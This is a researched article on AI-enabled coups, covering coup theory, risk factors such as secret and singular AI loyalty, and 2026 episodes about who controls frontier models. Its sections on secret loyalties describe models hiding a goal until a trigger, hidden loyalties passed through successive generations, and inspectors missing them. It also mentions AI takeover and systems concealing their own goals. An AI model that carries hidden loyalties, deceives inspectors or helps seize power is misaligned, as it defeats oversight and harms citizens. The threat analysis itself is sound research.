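# Preconditions for AI-enabled coups in established democracies, autocracies and fragile states

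## What a coup is and what makes one possible

An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure or extension of state power in which artificial intelligence (AI) does work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many people. Political scientists have studied coups for more than half a century, and researchers on the risks of advanced AI took up the subject much later. Every ruler and plotter has so far depended on soldiers, officials and other workers, some of whom could refuse to go along. The AI researchers worry that machines doing the same work might not refuse.

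People disagree about where AI-enabled coups would first become a real danger. Some say the countries that build the most advanced AI, others say fragile states, where coups are already common, and others say single-party autocracies, where one party controls access to office and policy. Sceptics reply that a well-established democracy is safe from coups with or without AI. Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "coup" and "first".

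### Coups and executive takeovers

Most scholars now define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Powell and Thyne (2011) settled on this definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* after comparing fourteen earlier datasets.

Under that definition, the target has to be the chief executive, so the Argentine officers who forced out President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959 but left him in office did not stage a coup. The perpetrators have to come from within the state, which rules out revolutions, rebel offensives and foreign invasions. They can have foreign help. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister in 1953 counts, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out. Perpetrators can also be civilians, such as Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, who led an attempt in 1962 that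 failed because he could not win over the army. Most coups cause no deaths, and the definition does not require any. Plots and rumours do not count, partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

An attempt counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him from power for three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that the threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but they preferred it to judging whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, since plotters seldom tell the truth about their aims. Powell still applies the seven-day rule in the version of the dataset he maintains. By these rules, there were 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12.

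Powell and Thyne struck 52 events from their list because the person seizing power was the leader already in office. Such an event is an executive takeover, in which a sitting leader removes checks on their power, either suddenly or gradually. The literature has no settled name for it. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, lists self-coup, autogolpe, executive coup and incumbent takeover, and adds "autocoup". In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja carried out an executive takeover when he dissolved a court that opposed him and called a referendum to give himself an unconstitutional third term. Soldiers then removed him in a coup in 2010.

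Many takeovers are slower than Tandja's and have no obvious date. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, the researcher Tom Davidson gives Venezuela as the fullest example. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but they could argue at length about which year it became so. In such cases leaders fill courts and legislatures with loyalists through steps that may each be lawful.

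Takeovers also seem to succeed more often than coups. Zhu counts 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024, of which 87 (79 percent) succeeded, compared with roughly half of coups. The comparison is rough because Zhu counts only leaders who refuse to hand over power when their term requires it, and leaves out those who strip other institutions of authority during their term.

Some scholars would exclude takeovers from the study of coups. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that nearly all autocrats purge officers and centralise power, so a category that included every purge would not be useful. This is a good reason to keep the two terms apart, but a weaker reason to ignore takeovers when the subject is AI, because many AI scenarios begin with a leader who is already in office.

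### Why a minority can win

Coups have succeeded with a few battalions against armies many times larger. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh tries to explain how, using a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a violent kind of election, which goes to the side with more support. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him as saying that "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Soldiers on both sides belong to the same army, and they want to avoid a civil war and avoid being on the losing side. Officers in Ghana told Singh that their own politics had little to do with their choice. They acted out of self-interest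 and responsibility for the men under them, and both gave them reason to join whichever side looked likely to win.

Singh uses a version of the game in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather agree than clash. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer who favours the government gets 2 if he and a colleague both defend it, 1 if both join the plotters, and 0 if they end up on opposite sides. If he thinks the colleague will join the plotters with probability q, his expected payoff is q from joining and 2(1 − q) from defending the government, so he joins once q passes two thirds. For an officer who favours the plotters, the payoffs of 2 and 1 are swapped, and he joins once q passes one third. Sympathy therefore moves the threshold, but either officer will take the side he likes less if he is confident enough that his colleague will take it too.

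The game has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone defends the government or everyone abandons it. As Davidson explained to AXRP, a regime that most soldiers dislike can survive for years because each soldier expects the others to enforce its orders. By the same logic, a tenth of an army can prevail over a majority that prefers the old government if the majority don't know they are a majority. The minority loses if the majority do know this and each of them knows that the others know.

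This explains why coups involve little bloodshed, since officers will not sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. It also explains why the Soviet attempt of 1991 collapsed even though the most senior officers backed it. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's account, in which Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters had no support. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off their assault on the parliament.

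Orbach, a historian of failed coups, accepts the general theory but not all of Singh's conclusions from it. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they leave out the European, Chinese and Japanese coups of earlier decades. Singh also gives ideology and civilians almost no weight. Yet in Tokyo in February 1936, a revolt by junior officers was gaining ground among the undecided until the emperor ordered the army to put it down, after which nobody who mattered could support it. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters announced that they had taken control but lost anyway. President Erdoğan could still address the country, the opposition parties denounced the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Rabinowitz similarly suggests that plotters may be able to claim victory convincingly only where the government has already lost its legitimacy.

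These cases count against the claim that beliefs about who is winning can be created from nothing, but they count less against the idea that officers act on what they expect other officers to do. The emperor's order worked because every officer knew how every other officer would interpret it. A constitution that soldiers have obeyed for generations can work in the same way, by giving each soldier good reason to expect the rest to stay loyal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) uses this reasoning to explain why military coups are rare in mature democracies.

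Singh's theory therefore implies a minimum coalition, the smallest group of people whose active help is needed to seize power. This coalition can be small. But because armies are made up of people, it has never been just one person, and the many who stay passive have to choose to do so.

### Loyal machines and unequal access

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar named three risk factors in an April 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. All three concern AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, persuasion, cyber operations and weapons design. They judged such AI to be well beyond the systems that existed when they wrote.

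An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader above the law or the institution. Forethought does not expect this by default, since there will be pressure to make government systems follow the law. It is still a concern because leaders have ordinary reasons to ask for obedience and a respectable argument for getting it, since a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces. During a crisis with a rival power, a government might buy autonomous weapons in a hurry and train them to follow both the law and the commander, without deciding which comes first when the two conflict. Part of the difficulty is specifying what the system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal and there is no agreed answer to how a machine should respond. The same problem arises outside the army. Civil servants can delay, refuse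 or report an improper order, and a leader who replaced them with obedient software would remove those checks.

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves someone other than its apparent principal. Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to try to create one. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, an executive could have each generation hide the loyalty in the next until the software reached the armed forces. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, although in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. Davidson sees large obstacles. Someone might examine a stored copy of the model years later, so the company would have to defeat tests that nobody had yet invented. A modern military also runs hundreds of different systems, and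 it may be very hard to bring them all under a single hidden controller.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. Forethought is concerned here with frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, including those that their developers have not released. Rising costs, faster progress by whoever is ahead, or a government decision to merge all development into one project could reduce the number of frontier developers. Inside each developer, automation and security rules could reduce the number of people with full use of the best system. The danger comes from the gap in capabilities, since rival groups could keep one another in check if everyone had the same capabilities.

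Singular and secret loyalty both require a government or military to have deployed AI in important roles, but exclusive access does not. It can help a leader plan an ordinary political campaign against the courts or, in the extreme case, help a company build its own forces. It is less clear that exclusive access would be enough alone. Davidson told AXRP that its most obvious use would be to get loyal systems adopted in government, which also depends on deployment, and that the routes that bypass deployment depend on stronger claims about what superintelligent AI could do. A state that has barely automated could therefore still be at risk, but the argument that it is requires more assumptions.

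In Singh's terms, loyal machines would take part of the army out of the coordination game, because a weapon designed to obey one person would do so whether or not others obeyed. Most soldiers contribute to a successful coup today by doing nothing. Davidson similarly suggests that loyalty in a tenth of the systems might be enough if designers had set the rest to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

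### Five preconditions

*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) gives the expected value of a coup attempt to a plotter as pB + (1 − p)C, where p is the chance of success, B is the payoff from success and C is the payoff from failure, which is negative and may mean prison or death. An attempt is worth making if this exceeds the value of leaving things as they are. Most of the causes of coups that scholars have proposed change the chance of success, as does most of what AI might add.

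Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million statistical models, covering 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were most consistently associated with coups. The link with earlier coups fits what scholars call the coup trap, in which one coup raises the chance of the next. None of this research was about AI, but together with Singh's theory and Forethought's risk factors, it suggests five features worth comparing across states.

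Institutional depth is the extent to which courts, legislatures, electoral bodies and the civil service hold power that a leader cannot easily take away. It is high in consolidated democracies, which have lasted long enough for their risk of breakdown to fall sharply and durably. The political scientist Milan Svolik has tried to measure this drop in risk. Depth is low in fragile states, which have weak institutions and little capacity to absorb economic, political or security shocks. A country can have institutional depth without being a democracy. For example, a single-party autocracy can have strong institutions that all answer to the party. Scholars disagree about how regime type affects coups, since democracies have more legitimacy but autocrats can spend more on prevention.

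Civilian control, the subordination of the armed forces to lawful civilian authority, is the classic protection against coups by generals, but it protects much less against coups by presidents. An army that obeys its civilian commander in everything helps a commander who wants to dissolve the legislature, while an army that obeys the law first stops him. Human soldiers usually obey both their commander and the law, but someone has to choose in advance which kind of obedience to build into machines.

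The rule of law, meaning that officials, judges and soldiers treat the law as binding on the leader, is therefore a separate condition. It depends on both habit and the text of the law. Davidson argues that the United States Constitution is plainly meant to limit a president's hold over the military, but he could not be confident that its wording forbids a robot army loyal to the president, because its drafters never imagined one.

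AI adoption in government means the use of AI in ministries, police forces and the military. How much it helps a coup plotter depends on the authority that the work carries. A plotter gains very little from software that summarises documents for a ministry, but a great deal from software that decides whose taxes to audit or that pilots armed drones.

Access to frontier AI concerns who in a country can use the strongest systems and on what terms. Whether a country has such systems is, by itself, a poor guide to the risk of a coup. A country with several competing developers, whose models are also available to the opposition, the courts and the press, may be safer than one where a single office controls the only strong model.

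How much these conditions matter depends on the perpetrator. A seizure of power by the leaders of an AI company would not count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's rules, because company executives are outside the state. It also has hardly any precedent. Fruit companies once helped to arrange coups in poor countries, but Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had taken over its own country. Arms makers need soldiers to use their weapons, and they have rivals who also supply the army. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a large lead in AI could leave a company without rivals. The entries below are judgements based on theory and scenarios, since no one has statistics on AI-enabled seizures.

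| Precondition | Military coup | Executive takeover | Seizure by an AI company's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional depth | High importance: weak institutions offer little resistance | High importance: courts and legislatures are the main obstacle | Moderate: regulators need the skill and authority to inspect the company |
| Civilian control | High: it shapes what officers expect of one another | Mixed: it protects only if soldiers put the law above the leader | Moderate: it helps if the military checks its suppliers closely |
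| Rule of law | High: it gives soldiers a shared reason to refuse | High: many steps towards a takeover pass through the courts | Moderate: it allows the state to investigate or break up the company |
| AI adoption in government | Low for a traditional coup, high if machines replace soldiers | High: singular loyalty depends on it | High for secret loyalty, low if the company builds its own forces |
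| Access to frontier AI | Low to moderate: past coups managed without it | Moderate: helpful, but loyal systems may be enough | Essential, and the company has it from the start |

The most useful contrast is between the last two columns. A head of state starts with legal authority and has to obtain the AI, while a company's leaders start with the AI and have to obtain or get around everything else. Davidson expects a president to act openly and claim a legitimate reason at each step, so there is no secret to expose, whereas a company has to rely on concealment.

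### Three readings of "where first"

Someone who asks which kind of country will be first to have an AI-enabled coup might want to know where a coup with some AI help is most likely, where AI makes possible a seizure of power that could not have happened before, or where a seizure would do the most harm, and so where to direct attention first.

An estimate of how likely a coup is should start with the base rate, which is how often coups have happened in comparable countries. Zhu, Powell and Thyne's updated dataset has 491 attempts since 1950 in about 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or roughly 4 percent. The attempts are spread very unevenly. By Singh's count, which Good Authority reports, 80 percent of the countries of sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000, as did 67 percent of those in Latin America and half of those in Asia. AI tools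 are now so common that plotters almost anywhere could make some use of them, so on base rates alone, AI-enabled coups are most likely in fragile states with a history of coups. But this counts even minor help from AI. A junta that used a chatbot to draft its first announcement would qualify, although the AI would not have replaced the cooperation of many people.

In countries where soldiers will not break the law and expect the same of their colleagues, replacing them with AI removes the main barrier to a coup. AI removes no important barrier where a colonel can already take the capital with a few hundred men. The coups that AI makes newly possible are therefore most likely in rich, highly automated states and those with frontier developers, including democracies with no coup in living memory.

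A hypothetical example shows how much these two answers can differ. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an attempt from 4 to 5 percent in a coup-prone country, and from 0.01 to 0.5 percent in an old democracy. The coup-prone country is still ten times likelier to see an attempt, so it matters more for forecasting next year's coups. But the democracy's risk has grown fiftyfold, and nearly all of it now comes from seizures that nobody could have carried out before, which makes the democracy the better case for studying what AI changes.

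The harm a coup does depends on what is lost and how long the loss lasts. Gassebner and colleagues cite research by the economist Erik Meyersson, who found that the damage coups do to economic growth comes from successful coups against democracies. Forethought argues that if rapid progress in AI gave one country dominance over all others, whoever seized that country could in effect rule the rest of the world. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the worst outcome as one in which a small group disempowers most people and nobody can later contest or reverse it. It notes that rulers have always needed a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and that loyal AI could end that dependence. The seven-day test of success would count such a permanent regime the same as one that lasted a week. The argument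 for putting the frontier country first depends on the premise that a lead in AI turns into dominance over other states. Without that premise, the harm falls mainly on the people of the country where the coup happens, and Davidson grants that it would be awful for them however weak the country was.

The three readings can lead to different conclusions about single-party autocracies. Davidson rates the risk of an executive takeover in China and Russia as very large, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps. If such a country also reached the AI frontier, the potential harm would be as great as anywhere. But AI would enable less that was not already possible. Davidson says a takeover in China might look only like the cementing of the existing system, not like a coup.

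## The case that countries building the most advanced AI face the risk first

The argument that frontier countries face the risk first starts from how few organisations build frontier AI. In April 2025, Forethought found that only three organisations (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. All three are American or American-owned. Forethought therefore treated the United States as the country at the frontier and China as one that might get there later. It warned that control of the best systems could pass from a few organisations to a few people, who could then seize power even where soldiers would never have joined an ordinary coup.

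### From a few organisations to a few people

Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to fall. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, a sum only the biggest companies could afford. Once a company has trained a model, serving one more customer costs little, so the industry has some features of a natural monopoly. A government might also merge the developers into one project to keep their work away from terrorists and rival states. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

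Developers also use new models themselves before they sell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and suggest that companies may keep some systems in-house for their whole working life to stay ahead of competitors. They admit that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally.

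Automated research could make this private use much more valuable. An AI system that can do AI research helps build a successor that is even better at it, so the leading company pulls further ahead. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic. Even short delays before release would then matter. If progress became ten times faster, six weeks of private use would give a company the same advantage over its customers as sixty weeks at the old pace.

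Finally, access could narrow inside the leading company. Its researchers currently need strong models to do their jobs, but if AI did those jobs, only senior leaders would need access. Forethought expects companies to restrict dangerous capabilities even among their own staff. It doubts that the restrictions would bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use by arguing that it saved time or reduced legal liability. A head of state could demand the same by citing national security. Either could end up with the equivalent of a huge expert staff who could not resign or talk to a journalist. When Forethought wrote, companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not know how large the gap had become.

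The early steps of the argument mostly describe what companies already do, while the later ones depend on a forecast about automated research. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed the gain to causes other than AI doing the research. It judged that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

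By November 2026, no company was visibly far ahead of the others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports similar scores for three companies on many tasks. On FrontierSWE, a coding test, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2 percent. Google's model came first on a test of business workflows. The gap was much wider on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, where Fable scored 41.3 percent and Astra 20.8 percent. These scores are only indirect evidence about exclusive access, because the companies had already released the models tested.

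If several companies have AI of similar strength, nobody has exclusive access. Davidson told AXRP that even two separate developers would bring much of this benefit. Each could inspect the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could use both, with one company's system controlling a robot and the other's able to shut it down. Such mutual checks have a modest precedent. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). But they tested only models that were already public, so the tests could not have revealed a lead hidden in unreleased ones.

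Forethought replies that a serious risk remains even with several equal companies. Competition restrains the companies much more than it restrains the government. A president who wants obedient AI needs only one willing supplier, and Davidson thinks that a handful of competing companies could find it hard to refuse. He still prefers several regulated developers to a single government project, but he told AXRP that a carefully designed central project could be safer than the situation in 2025, when very little constrained either the companies or the president.

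### Why a history without coups may not protect

The United States and other old democracies almost never have coups. On this argument, that is because soldiers there expect one another to stay loyal, but machines could replace the soldiers. No leader in these countries has been able to do without soldiers, so their record is weak evidence about what would happen if one could.

That reply covers only seizures that depend on force. Davidson told AXRP that established democracies are less secure against executive takeovers than against military coups, even without AI, and gave Hungary as a recent example of a leader gradually removing checks. Such takeovers are long contests between a leader and the institutions that resist him, and a leader with much better advice than the courts, the opposition and the press could win more of them. He would also have less need for an ideology to hold a large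 coalition together, since his policies would be carried out by software rather than by people he had to persuade.

It is unclear how soon AI could give such advice. Persuasion had advanced faster than Davidson expected, but he thought strategic planning would probably come later than coding and mathematics. A training process can check a proof or a program quickly, whereas a political plan may take years to succeed or fail. The advances that most worried governments in 2026 were in hacking and mathematics, which fits this prediction but does not show that AI could outmanoeuvre a legislature.

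The case for putting the frontier country first also rests on the danger to other countries. Davidson doubts that the United States would completely dominate other countries under its present system, even with a large lead in AI. Many powerful American groups value trade and allies, and competition among American companies keeps down the price of the AI they sell abroad. A dictator could override those groups and make every company charge foreign buyers the most they could pay. This argument assumes that foreigners could not buy comparable AI elsewhere, so the danger would be smaller if China or another country stayed close behind.

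### Davidson's estimate for the United States

In an August 2025 AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10 percent, "but it's very made up". He gave no time period for the estimate, which covered seizures of power by company leaders as well as by a president. His figure for a takeover by AI itself was about the same.

Davidson reached it by separating the steps he thought likely from those he doubted. He thought it fairly likely that a very small number of companies would build superintelligent AI, that the government or the companies' leaders would control it, and that those leaders would use it to increase their own influence at least a little. He said Elon Musk was already doing this by altering the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it promoted political views Musk liked. He was more doubtful that a company leader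 would decide to do something egregious, such as ordering that a secret loyalty be built into the AI, before anyone had introduced effective checks, and that the plan would then work.

Many executives might be unwilling to take the first step. Filan added that an executive who has just shown that an AI system can hide a loyalty has a selfish reason for restraint, because the system might also be hiding goals of its own. People with comfortable lives might not accept even a 5 percent chance of that. Davidson replied that a company willing to release such a system had already accepted that risk, and that adding a loyalty might not increase it much. But he conceded that a plotter would probably have to push AI into the army faster than rival companies did, which an executive who feared misaligned AI would not want to do.

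The second step is technically hard. The plotter would have to keep hidden control of many separate military systems while military contractors reviewed the designs with their own staff and AI. Armed forces also guard against foreign spies, including any inside AI companies, and the same precautions could expose a domestic plot. Forethought answers that control of a fraction of the forces might be enough, and that inspectors might miss a secret loyalty if the company's AI were much better than theirs, which again depends on a large lead.

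These obstacles matter less to a president, who can openly demand obedient systems and already oversees the security services. Davidson's two steps therefore describe a company's seizure of power better than a president's.

Davidson put the two steps at roughly 40 percent each, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 percent. To get his answer of 10 percent, each step would have to be about 32 percent, or there would have to be a third step with a probability of about 63 percent. The developments he called fairly likely could be that third step. He noticed while speaking that his answer might be too low, because a coup could come from either a company or the executive, and suggested adding the probabilities of the two routes. If each were 16 percent, the sum would be 32 percent, but this double-counts the cases in which both would succeed. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least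 one would succeed would be 1 − (1 − 0.16)², or 29 percent.

| Probability of each of the two steps | One route | At least one of two independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 30% | 9% | 17% |
| 40% | 16% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 44% |

Nobody has the evidence to say whether 20 or 50 percent is nearer the truth for either step, and the result for one route is about six times as high if both are 50 percent as it is if both are 20. The steps also affect each other, because people are more willing to attempt a coup they expect to succeed. A leader with a very capable AI adviser might wait until success was 80 percent likely. The chance of a successful coup would then be 32 percent if the chance of an attempt were still 40 percent, but only 4 percent if the right moment seldom came and the chance of an attempt fell to 5 percent.

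Spread evenly over twenty years, the 10 percent estimate for the United States comes to about 0.5 percent a year. Successful coups since 1950 have occurred at a rate of about 2 percent per country per year worldwide, and far more often in the countries most prone to them. So even if the estimate is right, it would not make the United States the most likely place for the next coup. It better supports the claim that AI could make a coup possible where it previously was not.

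### Who controlled the strongest models in 2026

Four episodes in 2026 give some evidence about who controls access to frontier AI. None was a coup or an attempt at one.

The first was the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. It announced the model about six weeks later but withheld it from the public, because Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction.

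Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work. *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic decided in June to add about 150 more, after weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

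Anthropic, a private company, chose to restrict access to Mythos, much as Forethought had predicted for advanced hacking capabilities. But access was far from exclusive in the sense that matters for a coup, because Anthropic's employees used Mythos widely and one of the outside partners, Google, was a direct competitor.

A model like Mythos could still shrink the minimum coalition. If AI can do the work of a team of skilled hackers, fewer people are needed to disrupt important networks during a political crisis. But a shortage of hackers has seldom held plotters back. They would still need some armed units to act and the rest to stand aside, and Forethought judged in 2025 that armies had too few autonomous weapons for hacking to replace those units. Glasswing also made disruption harder, since its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June and could begin to repair them.

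Access widened over the year. Anthropic released the Fable models, which have Mythos-level capabilities but include safeguards that block or limit risky uses, and by November it was inviting security teams and life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2. In September, OpenAI similarly planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). For most purposes, a company's private lead over the public therefore lasted months, although each new model could create another lead.

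On 12 June, the US government showed that it could overrule a company's decisions about who uses its models. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the cause was a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

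Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The order did not bar American employees, so it is a real example of a security rule that would leave fewer people inside a developer able to use its best system. But it was public within a day and lasted less than three weeks, so it offered little opportunity to gain an advantage secretly.

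The third episode remained secret for longer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had revealed on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

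VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that Google had made similar but lesser progress. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, though it was unclear whether all of them did. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and thought it was sensible.

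The separate discoveries are better evidence about rivalry than public test scores, because they came from models that the companies had not released. They suggest that no company had this capability to itself. For months, however, only a small number of people in a few companies and agencies knew about the weaknesses. The NSA's scrutiny partly addresses the worry that nobody outside a company can see what its internal models can do. It is a better safeguard against a company's leaders than against a president, because the NSA is part of the executive branch.

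Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the terms on which the government could use Claude, which the armed forces had used since 2024. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for those purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

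On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*). Anthropic sued in two courts. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges were reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk.

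The courts then reached opposite conclusions. A federal judge in California ruled in August that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence to doubt it could depend on Claude in the field, because of the limits Anthropic had built into the model and the public dispute over the contract. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law was not aimed at a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

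The dispute shows that a company can refuse the government's terms but may lose its place as a supplier if it does. This fits Davidson's view that companies would be in a weak position to resist a president who demanded AI without limits. The disputed restrictions concerned surveillance and weapons, but Forethought wants developers to write similar rules against assisting coups into their government contracts. If the September ruling stands, suppliers will have a commercial reason to leave such rules out. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

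## The case that long-established democracy protects

Sceptics think long-established democracies are among the states least at risk of a seizure of power, whether or not they build the best AI. Rich democracies that have lasted for generations almost never collapse, and they have survived wars, depressions and a great deal of new technology. They also settle most of their conflicts through the courts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, went to court, and one judge ruled against the government. Sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk only if the case for what loyal AI systems might do were strong enough to outweigh this record.

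The record is strong evidence that long-established democracy protects against military coups, but weaker evidence that it protects against executive takeovers, which now end democracies more often.

### Age and the risk of a coup

Nobody can directly observe whether a democracy is consolidated. One that has lasted thirty years may be secure or just lucky. In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) inferred consolidation from the ages at which democracies have failed. He used a change-point model, which allows the yearly risk of breakdown to shift at some age, to estimate the age at which a shift would best explain the observed failures. If old democracies failed as often as young ones, he would find no such age. Svolik treats a drop in risk as evidence of consolidation only if it is large, lasting and statistically significant.

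In *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), a summary for general readers, Svolik counts 90 breakdowns of democracy between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were military coups, 27 were executive takeovers, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings. He finds that the risk of a coup drops sharply once a democracy has lasted about two decades, from 1 in 33 a year to 1 in 200. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of a breakdown within twenty years would be about 46 percent at the higher rate and about 10 percent at the lower one. AI would have to raise an older democracy's yearly risk about sixfold to return it to the level of a new one.

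Svolik does not make clear whether these figures measure the risk of military coups alone or of every kind of breakdown, including executive takeovers. He calls them the annual risk of "a breakdown", but he gives them straight after a sentence about military coups, and the narrower reading fits the surrounding text better. On that reading, an older democracy faces the risk of an executive takeover on top of the 1 in 200. On either reading, the figures cover poor older democracies as well as rich ones, so they probably overstate the danger in the richest.

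Svolik found that the risk of a coup falls as a democracy ages, but he found no comparable drop in the risk of an executive takeover, in which a leader gathers too much power.

Coups and takeovers also have partly different causes, according to Svolik. Both are more likely in poor countries and stagnating economies. Coups were the main way democracies ended during the Cold War, and they are most likely in former military dictatorships, such as Egypt and Thailand. Takeovers tend to happen in new democracies that are rich in natural resources or have a presidential constitution, such as Russia and Venezuela. The United States has never been a military dictatorship but has a presidential constitution, so these results are more reassuring about the risk of a military coup there than about the risk of a takeover by a president.

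Svolik's data included only 27 takeovers over two centuries, so a real drop in risk could be hard to detect. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, examined the same question with more recent data and models that let risk decline gradually. In two of his three datasets, democracies with longer experience were less likely to suffer a takeover. In the third, age made no clear difference to takeovers or coups. He also found no reliable link between presidential constitutions and either takeovers or coups. Age may therefore give some protection against ambitious leaders, but the evidence is mixed.

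### Estimates for the United States

Treisman also estimated how likely the United States is to stop being a democracy. He later published a revised version of the paper as *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023). His models estimate a country's hazard, the chance that its democracy will fail in a given year if it has lasted until then. They account for income, economic growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and how democratic neighbouring countries are.

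The answer depends on what counts as failure, so Treisman used several measures. Polity and V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) are academic projects that score countries on many features of their politics. Freedom House, a campaigning organisation, rates countries as free, partly free or not free. The Lexical Index records whether a country holds competitive elections in which nearly all adults can vote. The last column of the table assumes that the yearly risk stays constant.

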